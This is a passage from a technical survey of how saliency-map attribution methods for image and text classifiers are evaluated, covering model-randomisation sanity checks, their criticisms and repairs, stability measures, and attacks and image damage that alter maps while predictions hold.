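and the gradient map is (0, 0, −3, −2, 2, 1, 0, 0). It is zero everywhere except around the edge. The weights 1, 1 and −3 are arbitrary, and no training was involved. This particular filter catches only edges that go from dark to bright, since in a row that went from bright to dark it would never switch on.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers, but they did not prove it. The derivation also leaves a gap because it concerns the plain gradient, which passed the weight test in deep networks. For Guided Backpropagation, Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues, who showed that the method partly reconstructs the input image and, under certain conditions, does so even when the weights are random.

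### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector doesn't use a model, so randomising the weights or labels can't change its output, and it fails both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with maps from Inception v3 for three photographs, using SSIM and HOG correlation to measure similarity. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector's output, and they also changed least under randomisation.

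They then erased everything in an image except its edges and recomputed the maps. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like the ones for the full image. This is weaker evidence on its own, because a good classifier may also rely on edges. Combined with the randomisation results, it suggests that these two methods mostly process the image and reveal little about the model. A viewer who already expects the classifier to use a bird's beak may still take the lines drawn there as confirmation.

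### Object detectors

An object detector outputs a class and four box coordinates for each object it finds in an image, and each of these outputs can have its own saliency map. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended both randomisation tests to such models. They ran the weight test on Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They tried Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad.

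They scored the change with SSIM and by eye. For the visual scoring, they used six criteria, such as whether the randomised model's map looked like an edge detector's output, whether it still highlighted only the object of interest, and whether its texture had changed. A combination of detector and method could score at most 7, and a higher score meant that the maps depended more on the weights.

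| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. For Guided Backpropagation, this is because the method differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The two methods are therefore identical on that detector, and Guided Backpropagation's perfect score there doesn't contradict the failures reported in 2018.

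Faster R-CNN's low score came from a checkerboard pattern that appeared in the Guided Backpropagation maps as the weights became random. The pattern also raised SSIM, even though it had moved across the image, because one checkerboard is similar to another.

This evidence is weak because the scores rest on 15 images and on subjective judgements. The paper also contradicts itself. Its results section reports that every method passed the weight test, but its conclusion says that SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights and that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The label test, however, covered only a version of SSD, trained on sonar images of marine debris because retraining on COCO would have taken too long. For that test, Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised the class labels and added noise to the box coordinates. All the maps changed, though for some objects only in intensity and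 texture. A comparison of normalised maps would miss a change in intensity. Because the results were uneven, the researchers suggested running the tests separately for each class.

### How researchers use the weight test now

The 2018 results concern particular methods on networks that are now old. The weight test has become routine, and researchers who propose a new attribution method often run the test on it and report the result in a paragraph or an appendix, although others have raised serious objections to the test and proposed repairs. Some also randomise things other than the weights. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies the weight test to five attribution methods on a ResNet-50, and also shuffles the pixels of the image and measures the L2 distance between the maps.

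Much of the current work is on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and mix information between them through attention. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed one that keeps the patches separate, so that each logit is a sum of contributions from individual patches. Those contributions form the saliency map. They ran the cascade and scored it with rank correlation and Pearson correlation, ignoring the sign of the result. Both correlations fell below 0.5 when the final layer was randomised, then levelled off. This is expected from the design, because the final layer's weights convert each patch's contribution into a score for the class.

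The low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights, though Jeanneret and colleagues take it as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The contributions add up to the logit, which supports their claim much better and doesn't need a randomisation test.

Whether a method passes can depend on which score is used. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two networks with no negative weights, so that subtracting one network's output from the other's gives exactly the original output. They computed maps from the split version using SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP. For the weight test, they randomised only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and reported three scores, all of which should be low if the maps depend on those layers. Deconvolution, in the table, is an older method related to Guided Backpropagation.

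| Method | HOG correlation | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Deconvolution | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.73 | 0.15 to 0.32 |
| SplitGrad, six versions | 0.68 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

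Deconvolution hardly changed under randomisation when measured by rank correlation, while Integrated Gradients changed strongly. Deconvolution changed more than Integrated Gradients when measured by SSIM. Zimmermann and Loho write that SplitCAM and SplitGrad changed more than all the baselines, particularly on rank correlation and SSIM, but their figures support this only for SSIM. Every version of SplitCAM and SplitGrad changed less than Integrated Gradients on HOG correlation.

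They acknowledge that SplitLRP is fairly insensitive to the randomisation. They attribute this to the very large numbers that build up when a network has no negative weights to cancel them, which leave the last three layers with almost no influence on the map.

Cosine similarity can be even more misleading. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a vision transformer with a built-in map. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between the patches in the old and new maps was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity between the maps was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure.

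The high cosine follows from the kind of map. For two unrelated maps whose values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+s^2}$$

If no value is negative and the values typically vary by 20% around their mean, the cosine comes to 0.96. Two smooth, positive maps will therefore almost always score close to 1. For comparison, Integrated Gradients had a cosine of 0.628 in the same test. *qZACH-ViT* rightly concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth, positive maps.

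*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tries to avoid comparing maps at all. It treats the backward calculation as a set of routes from the logit down to the pixels, each with a probability, and compares the routes of the trained and randomised networks. If $\Pi_A(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_B(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of route $\zeta$ in the two networks, the Hellinger distance between them is

$$H = \sqrt{1-\sum_\zeta\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

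The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the networks share no routes. When layers were randomised one after another, the distance jumped at the first layer and then stayed near its value for a fully random network. The maps changed less. On a vision transformer, maps from one form of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, ignoring sign, and a HOG correlation of 0.469. The calculation had therefore changed almost completely, but much of that change disappeared when the routes were added up into a map.

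This shows where the problem arises, but the problem still matters because, as *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges, a user sees the map and not the routes. Like a similarity score, the distance between routes also needs a reference value. On VGG-16, one of the paper's two ways of defining the routes gives a distance of 1.000 even between two photographs of the same class in the same trained network, so a distance of 1 after randomisation would mean very little in that case.

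## What a pass or a fail in the randomisation test means

A method may fail the weight test because it ignores what the model learned, but its maps can also stay similar because of the choice of task, the way the experimenter processed the maps, or the parts of the network that keep working when its top layers are random. Critics have argued for each of these other explanations, though none of them disputes that a map should depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey still list failing the test as the typical fault of methods that rewrite the backpropagation rules, such as Guided Backpropagation.

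A software error caused part of the best-known fail. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues kept Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers had been randomised. Without the bug, Guided Backpropagation maps still don't change when only the last layer is randomised, but they do change once the early layers are randomised too. The method therefore depends on some of the weights, and the dispute is about what it means that the others have no effect.

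### The task can make different models look alike

Every MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background, so a trained network has to use the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit. A perfect attribution method could then mark the digit for both networks and fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suspect a similar effect in ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object.

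They set the problem out as a causal graph. The task $T$, a distribution of images and labels, affects the model $M$ that learns from it and the image $X$ that comes from it. The saliency map $S$ depends on both $M$ and $X$. Model and map are therefore connected directly, $M \to S$, and also through the task, $M \leftarrow T \to X \to S$. The connection through the task is called a back-door path. To measure the model's own effect on the map, an experimenter has to compare models within each task and then average over tasks:

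$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random model. The 2018 test is the special case that includes only natural tasks.

For their simplest new task, Yona and Greenfeld erased the bottom half of MNIST digits with probability ½ and trained a network to tell erased digits from intact ones. Guided Backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network, even on an intact digit. If the ordinary task and the new one are equally likely, an intact digit is twice as likely to come from the ordinary task, which never erases anything. $\Lambda$ is then two thirds of the difference on the ordinary task plus one third of the difference on the new task. For Guided Backpropagation, the difference is about zero only on the ordinary task.

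Their other experiments put two objects in each image, so that they knew which one a correct map should mark. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. They also paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label always coming from the same group of five classes. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In both experiments, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and the maps from random networks looked different.

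So Guided Backpropagation can reveal something about a model, at least on tasks like these. The evidence consists of example maps for two methods, which the researchers judged by eye. The revised criterion is also very easy to meet, because one suitable task is usually enough to make $\Lambda$ nonzero. An edge detector would still fail it, but Yona and Greenfeld say it may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

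Networks trained on different tasks can differ in every layer, including the early ones that Guided Backpropagation does depend on. So these experiments don't show that its maps reflect the later layers, which turn the network's features into class scores.

### Signs and the input multiplier

The weight test first appeared in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The paper reported that random networks produce maps that look much like those of trained networks and are also numerically similar. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent.

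Sundararajan and Taly objected that the workshop paper had used absolute values and had counted the black background of MNIST digits. As with the simplified digit in the previous section, the background scores zero for every network, which pushes the rank correlation towards 1. They repeated the comparison on 50 digits.

| Values compared | Rank correlation between trained and randomised networks |
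|---|---|
| Absolute, all pixels | Close to 1 |
| Absolute, non-black pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed, all pixels | 0 |

Even the 0.4 correlation between maps from trained and random networks comes from the pixel brightness that both maps contain. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by unrelated random vectors, the results had a correlation of 0.424. The maps from the two networks were therefore about as similar as if their gradients had nothing in common.

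The full 2018 paper answered part of this objection by also reporting signed correlations, but its warning about misled viewers still holds. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people look at pictures, not correlations, and suggest showing positive and negative evidence in separate channels. In their pictures of an 8, parts of the digit flip from positive to negative as the network becomes random. The pass therefore applies to the signed map of Integrated Gradients, and someone who looks at an unsigned heatmap can't rely on it.

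Researchers still use absolute values in this test. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because input structure can keep similarity high after randomisation, but it retains the rank correlation of absolute values, which has the same weakness.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of the similarity comes from the input by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier $(x_i - x'_i)$ while randomising an Inception network from the top. With the multiplier, the maps kept the structure of the image. Without it, they looked random from the third layer on, and SSIM was about half as high.

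The drawback of leaving out the multiplier is that the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. In the two-pixel model from the first section, leaving it out would turn the black-baseline map (0.6, 0.9) back into the gradient, (3, 1). Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing the map with and without the multiplier to see how much the input contributes.

They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and its score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores cancel, so the sum retains little of the input's structure. The word scores changed as soon as randomisation began, with or without the multiplier.

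Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps respond more strongly to randomisation in text than in images. However, their main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation, the typical value was near zero for both. Much of the difference between images and text may therefore come from the choice of score.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of a neural network for weather forecasting, checks the input's influence more directly. It compares the input with the trained model's map and with the maps of five randomised models. If the randomised models' maps closely resemble the input, they may resemble the trained model's map because of the multiplier. For each prediction, the published comparison uses the randomised model whose map is closest to the trained model's, which is the choice least favourable to the method being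 tested. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both did well.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues start from a conflict between the weight test and occlusion, a form of deletion test that here blurs the regions a map scores highest. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better in the occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but Guided Backpropagation does much worse than those three in the weight test. The maps that change most under randomisation were therefore worse at finding the regions that matter to the prediction.

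Binder and colleagues explain part of this by splitting the network in two:

$$f(x,\theta_R) = g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

The lower part $\phi$ keeps its trained weights, and the upper part $g$ has the random weights $\theta_R$. If changing a pixel doesn't change the output of $\phi$, it can't change the network's output, whatever $g$ is. Suppose $\phi$ computes only $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1)$ from a two-pixel image. Pixel 2 has no effect on the network's output whether $g$ is trained or random, so a faithful map must give it zero in both cases. This agreement raises the similarity score, and a map could avoid it only by being less faithful.

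Researchers randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and compared its LRP maps from before and after. In both sets of maps, facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out, while a lake surface, skin and grass had little relevance.

Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit receives a set of strong activations, each at least $K$ times as large as any in a set of weak ones, and its weights are random with mean zero. If the strong set's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak set's total matches or exceeds it is at most

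$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of weak activations}}{\text{number of strong activations}}}$$

With $K = 10$, this is about 3% when there are equal numbers of weak and strong activations, and about 9% when there are nine times as many weak ones. A region that strongly activates the last trained layer will therefore probably dominate the map, whatever happens in the layers above. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit and show examples for whole networks.

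Their third argument concerns skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When they randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should then stay similar too, because the model still behaves similarly. Locally, the network behaves like $A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$, where $B$ passes through the skip connection and randomisation doesn't change it.

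This third argument applies better to randomising one layer at a time than to the cascade, because the cascade begins at the output layer, which no skip connection bypasses. Hedström and colleagues found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to chance, about 0.1%, as soon as one layer was randomised, whether they started at the output end of the network or the image end.

The order of randomisation still made a large difference to the maps. When Hedström and colleagues started randomising at the image end of the network, SSIM fell faster and the gaps between methods shrank. Even Guided Backpropagation and the form of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, which had seemed almost unaffected, responded more strongly to the weights. This result supports Binder and colleagues' claim that the usual order leaves useful features in place, but it also fits the criticism that some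 methods depend only on the early layers.

### Evidence that some methods do ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues make that charge, and they have a theorem for the positive-only form of LRP. Passing relevance down one layer under this rule is a multiplication by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting signal in nearly the same direction. Take a network in which each layer's matrix is

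$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and start with (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. After one layer, the signals are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three, they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the maps for the two classes are almost the same. If the upper 0.4 becomes −0.4, the two signals stay at right angles however many layers follow.

Sixt and colleagues found the effect in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs. For the affected methods, the SSIM between the maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class was very close to 1. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. The basic LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions, was not affected.

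An ablation supports this explanation. DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference image, was the only one of the modified backpropagation methods to pass. It lets positive and negative evidence influence each other as it works back from the output to the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's signals converged like those of the other methods.

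Comparing the maps for two classes is the best reply to Binder and colleagues, because it requires no randomisation. Features that survive randomisation can explain why a random network's map resembles the original, but not why a method gives the same map for "cat" and "dog" in a trained network. This insensitivity to class may also explain some of the conflict with occlusion tests. Sixt and colleagues point out that images in the usual datasets contain a single class of object, which hides the fault. On such images, a map can mark the object regardless of the class and still find the regions that matter.

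A method can also pass the test with only superficial changes to its maps. One popular combination of LRP rules uses the basic rule for the final layers and a rule that favours positive evidence for the convolutional layers. Its VGG-16 maps change under randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues found that areas of the image mostly become brighter or dimmer while the fine structure stays the same.

The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward calculation nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers an explanation that covers both methods. A ReLU unit is active when its weight vector points roughly the same way as the input. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and three active units have weight vectors of length 1 at 0°, 45° and −45°. If the backward signals reaching them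 are 1, 1 and −1, the gradient is (1, 1.41), which is 55° away from the input. Guided Backpropagation discards the −1 and gives (1.71, 0.71), which is 22.5° away. Zheng and colleagues prove that when a network with one hidden layer has very many random units pointing evenly in all directions, its map is approximately the input itself.

They disagree with Binder and colleagues about the role of strong activations. On VGG-16, they computed maps from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations and from only the smallest 10% of those above zero. In the higher layers, both sets of maps matched the input equally well, so the size of the activations doesn't seem to be what keeps these maps the same.

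Zheng and colleagues also tried deleting weights instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence that the methods are not inherently insensitive to the top layers. But the deletion kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer, and a method could respond to such a drastic change and still be useless for debugging.

### Two repaired versions of the test

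Hedström and colleagues call the weight test MPRT, for model parameter randomisation test, and propose two replacements. Smooth MPRT deals with noise in the maps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the image with slight random noise.
2. Compute a map of each copy with the trained model and average the maps.
3. Randomise the layer nearest the image, compute maps of the same copies and average those.
4. Compare the two averages, then randomise the next layer up and repeat.

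If $e_i$ is the trained model's map of copy $i$, $\hat e_{l,i}$ is the map after randomisation has reached layer $l$, and $\rho$ is a similarity score such as SSIM, the result is

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_{l,i}\right)$$

The scores changed little beyond 50 copies, but using 50 still requires computing 50 maps for each model at every step. Averaging also turns a gradient map into a SmoothGrad map, so the test no longer evaluates the plain gradient that a user would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing the noise can make the result unrepresentative.

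Efficient MPRT drops the similarity score. It computes one map with the trained model and one with a fully random model, and measures how much more complex the second is. To get the complexity $\xi$, it sorts the map's values into $B = 100$ bins and takes the entropy of the histogram, where $p_b$ is the share of values in bin $b$:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log p_b, \qquad q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

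A random model's predictions are less certain, so a faithful map should become less orderly when the model is randomised. Suppose a map's values are sorted into four bins, which hold 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the values for the trained model and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the random model. The entropy rises from 0.59 to 1.28, and the score, which is the relative increase, is about 1.2. Pure noise has high entropy both before and after randomisation, so it scores about zero, although it does extremely well on the original test.

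But a histogram doesn't record position. If randomisation moved every high value from the bird to the sky, the score would be zero even though the map had changed completely. The score can also rise if the values spread out while the pixels keep exactly the same ranking. Efficient MPRT therefore measures something different from the original test.

To see whether the repairs help, Hedström and colleagues scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give the same results after slight changes to the image or the model and different results after drastic ones. They used four combinations of model and dataset, each with four groups of attribution methods. The averages of their published scores are:

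| Setting | Original MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| All 16 settings | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

One of the repaired tests came first in every setting, but often by less than the variation between runs. Nearly all of Efficient MPRT's advantage came from the small networks, and on ImageNet it was hardly better than the original test. Neither repair deals with Yona and Greenfeld's objection, because the result still depends on the task. Hedström and colleagues warn that even the size of the objects in the images may affect Efficient MPRT.

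### How to read a result

A fail shows that the map is no evidence of what the model learned on the task tested. The map may still be correct, for example on an MNIST digit, but a network that had learned nothing would have produced the same one. A fail on one task doesn't show that the method would fail on every task. A pass shows only that the weights affect the map.

| Result | Likely explanations | Next check |
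|---|---|---|
| The map stays the same when the whole network is random | The method ignores the weights, or the image offers only one thing to mark | Use images with two objects, only one of which determines the label |
| The map stays the same when only the top layers are random | The method ignores those layers, or the features below them still dominate | Compare the trained model's maps for two classes, and randomise from the image upwards |
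| Absolute values stay similar but signed values don't | The shape comes largely from the input | Leave out the input multiplier, and compare the map with the input |
| The map changes completely | The map depends on the weights, or it is mostly noise | Add slight noise to the image and see how much the trained model's map changes |

The size of the change in a saliency map shouldn't decide which method is better, because nobody knows how much a correct map ought to change. That depends on how much of the model's behaviour remains after randomisation. If a method passes whenever randomisation has an effect on its maps, as Binder and colleagues propose, all ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested pass, including Guided Backpropagation.

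Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad under Efficient MPRT, the reverse of the 2018 finding. No method was consistently best. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a form of LRP ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

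## Small changes to the image, random and worst-case

Stability tests measure how much the saliency map changes when the image is changed slightly and the model is kept fixed, whereas randomisation tests change the model. The evaluator has to decide how large a change to the image to allow, and whether to consider the typical change or the worst one. These choices can affect whether a method looks stable or fragile.

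### Three measures of stability

Let $M(x)$ be the map of image $x$, and let $x'$ be a nearby image. The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|M(x)-M(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

Checking every nearby image is impossible, so the search used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next image to try based on the results so far. The limit was 200 evaluations per image, but 40 each for LIME and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, because their maps take longer to compute. On MNIST digits, slight noise hardly changed the predicted probability but changed many of the maps considerably. LIME did worst, probably because it scores whole patches at once.

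Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of this ratio is ideal and use it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons need care, because multiplying a method's scores by ten also multiplies its ratio by ten.

Max-sensitivity leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|M(x')-M(x)\|$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, prefer the largest change in the map to the Lipschitz ratio, because gradient maps of ReLU networks can jump between two almost identical images, which makes the ratio unbounded. They scaled every map to length 1 so that methods with large scores had no disadvantage. Two maps are then 1.41 apart if they are uncorrelated and 2 apart if they are opposites. On ImageNet, the largest distance found for gradient times input averaged 1.16, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about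 0.33 between the original map and the most different one.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that both measures assume the model treats the two images alike. A network can reach the same class by a different internal route, and then the map ought to change. Their relative input stability compares percentage changes:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

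The divisions inside the norms are pixel by pixel, and only neighbours with the same predicted class are included. Relative representation stability replaces the denominator with the percentage change in the network's hidden activations, and relative output stability replaces it with the raw change in the logits. Despite the names, high values of all three measures mean instability.

Agarwal and colleagues tested these measures on tables of credit, bail and income records. SmoothGrad was the most stable of seven methods when they divided by the change in representation or output. The formula is less suited to images because it uses percentage changes. A black pixel has the value 0, so its percentage change is undefined. A pixel whose score rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101 counts as a hundredfold change, although nobody would see it in the map.

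| Measure | Neighbourhood in the original experiments | Search | Must the prediction stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Each input may change by up to 0.1 | Up to 200 evaluations, chosen by optimisation | Not in the formula |
| Max-sensitivity | Each input may change by up to 0.1 | 50 random neighbours | Not in the formula |
| Relative stability | Very slight noise | 50 random neighbours | Yes |

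When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 of the usual 255 grey levels, and a person can often see it.

### One small model, six scores

A model with two pixels and one ReLU shows how much the measures differ:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+x_2-1.4)+x_2$$

At the image (0.2, 0.9), the ReLU's input is 0.1, so it is active. The output is 1.0 and the gradient map is (3, 2). At the neighbour (0.15, 0.9), the ReLU's input is −0.05, so it is off. The output is 0.9 and the map is (0, 1). The maps differ by (3, 1), a distance of 3.16. The first score fell by 100% and the second by 50%, so the vector of relative changes is (1, 0.5) in size, with a length of 1.12.

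| Measure, for this one neighbour | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio | 3.16 / 0.05 | 63 |
| Max-sensitivity, original scores | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Max-sensitivity, maps scaled to length 1 | Distance from (0.83, 0.55) to (0, 1) | 0.94 |
| Relative input stability | 1.12 / 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Relative representation stability | 1.12 / 1 | 1.1 |
| Relative output stability | 1.12 / 0.1 | 11 |

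The representation score is low because the ReLU switched off completely, which changed the hidden activations about as much as the map changed. The output score is high because the logit moved only a little.

The scores also depend on how the search for neighbours is done. The closest image that switches the ReLU off is 0.032 away, and there the Lipschitz ratio reaches 100 instead of 63. If each pixel may change by only 0.02, no neighbour switches the ReLU off and every score is zero. At the neighbour (0.13, 1.0), the output is again exactly 1.0 while the map is (0, 1), so relative output stability divides by $\epsilon_{\min}$ and the result depends on the small value the evaluator chose for it.

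Random sampling finds the switch easily with two pixels, but not with 150,528 input values. Suppose a unit gives all of these values equal weight and each may change by up to $r$. Random changes mostly cancel, but if every value moves by $r$ in the same direction, the unit's input shifts by 672 times the standard deviation of the random shift. The 50 random neighbours that Yeh and colleagues used therefore give a lower limit on max-sensitivity, which may be far below the true value.

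### Adding a constant to every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test in which the image changes only in how the computer stores it. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixels from 0 to 1. Then they made a second network for the same digits stored from −1 to 0, and changed only the biases of the first layer to compensate:

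$$x_2 = x_1+m, \qquad b_2 = b_1-w^{\top}m$$

The two networks have the same weights and give the same outputs for every digit, so Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' saliency maps should be identical. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this test, while gradient times input and LRP failed. Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method it averaged.

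In the linear model from the first section, with weights (3, 1) and image (0.2, 0.9), the shifted image is (−0.8, −0.1) and the bias becomes 4, which keeps the output at 1.5. Gradient times input changes from (0.6, 0.9) to (−2.4, −0.1). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changes in the same way, because zero used to mean black and now means white. With a baseline of −1, the new value for black, it gives (0.6, 0.9) again.

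Whether the test is fair to Integrated Gradients depends on what "the same baseline" means. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard to every image, and it appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps even with a uniform black baseline. But if the baseline gets the same checkerboard, the difference $x-x'$ between image and baseline doesn't change, and neither do the gradients along the line between them, so the map is exactly the same. Keeping the baseline black changed the difference between image and baseline, so it is not a mistake for the map to change too.

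The practical warning still holds, because many image pipelines subtract an average before passing the image to the network. A zero baseline then represents that average, even if the user doesn't know it. Gradient times input has no baseline setting to correct this. Passing the test means little, since the gradient does so simply because the two networks share their weights.

### Attacks that change the map and keep the prediction

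Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a change, mostly invisible to a person, that made the gradient map for a photograph of a bull mastiff look very different. The classifier still named the same breed, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308.

Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues were the first to show that small changes to an image can substantially alter its saliency map, according to Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues then showed in 2019 that an attacker can also choose the new map, making it match almost any target picture while the prediction stays the same.

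Repetto and colleagues attacked maps of medical images with a procedure of this kind:

1. Compute the map of the original image and note its $k$ highest-scoring pixels.
2. Change the image in the direction that lowers those pixels' average score, with a small penalty for disturbing the prediction.
3. Reduce any change larger than 2/255, about two grey levels, to that limit.
4. Repeat up to 100 times and keep the altered image with the lowest score among those that preserve the prediction.

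On photographs of skin lesions classified by a ResNet-50, the SSIM between the maps before and after the attack was 0.29 for the plain gradient, 0.53 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.62 for SmoothGrad. These scores would be easier to interpret alongside those for random changes of the same size, because gradient maps are noisy enough to get a low SSIM without an attack.

### Ordinary damage to medical images

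Scans also change without an attack. Repetto and colleagues lowered the contrast of the same kinds of image, compressed them as JPEG files and added speckle, a grainy noise. They tested eight networks and ten attribution methods. The results below are for the ResNet-50 on skin lesions, where it classified 91% of the unaltered images correctly.

| Change to the image | Accuracy afterwards | SSIM, Grad-CAM++ | SSIM, SmoothGrad | L2 distance, SmoothGrad |
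|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of up to 2/255 | Predictions held | 0.53 | 0.62 | 9.49 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 | 9.54 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 9.59 |
| Speckle | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 9.60 |

Grad-CAM++ shows why random and worst-case tests can't replace each other. Its maps hardly changed when the image's contrast was lowered, but a much smaller change to the image, designed to alter the map, cut the map's similarity to the original to 0.53.

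Strangely, SmoothGrad's scores are almost the same for a two-level attack as for speckle that ruins many of the predictions. SmoothGrad adds fresh random noise each time it runs, so two maps of the same unchanged image also differ. The figure of about 0.62 probably reflects that difference, with little effect from the damage. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of one untouched image would settle this, and every stability test of a method with random steps should include the same comparison.

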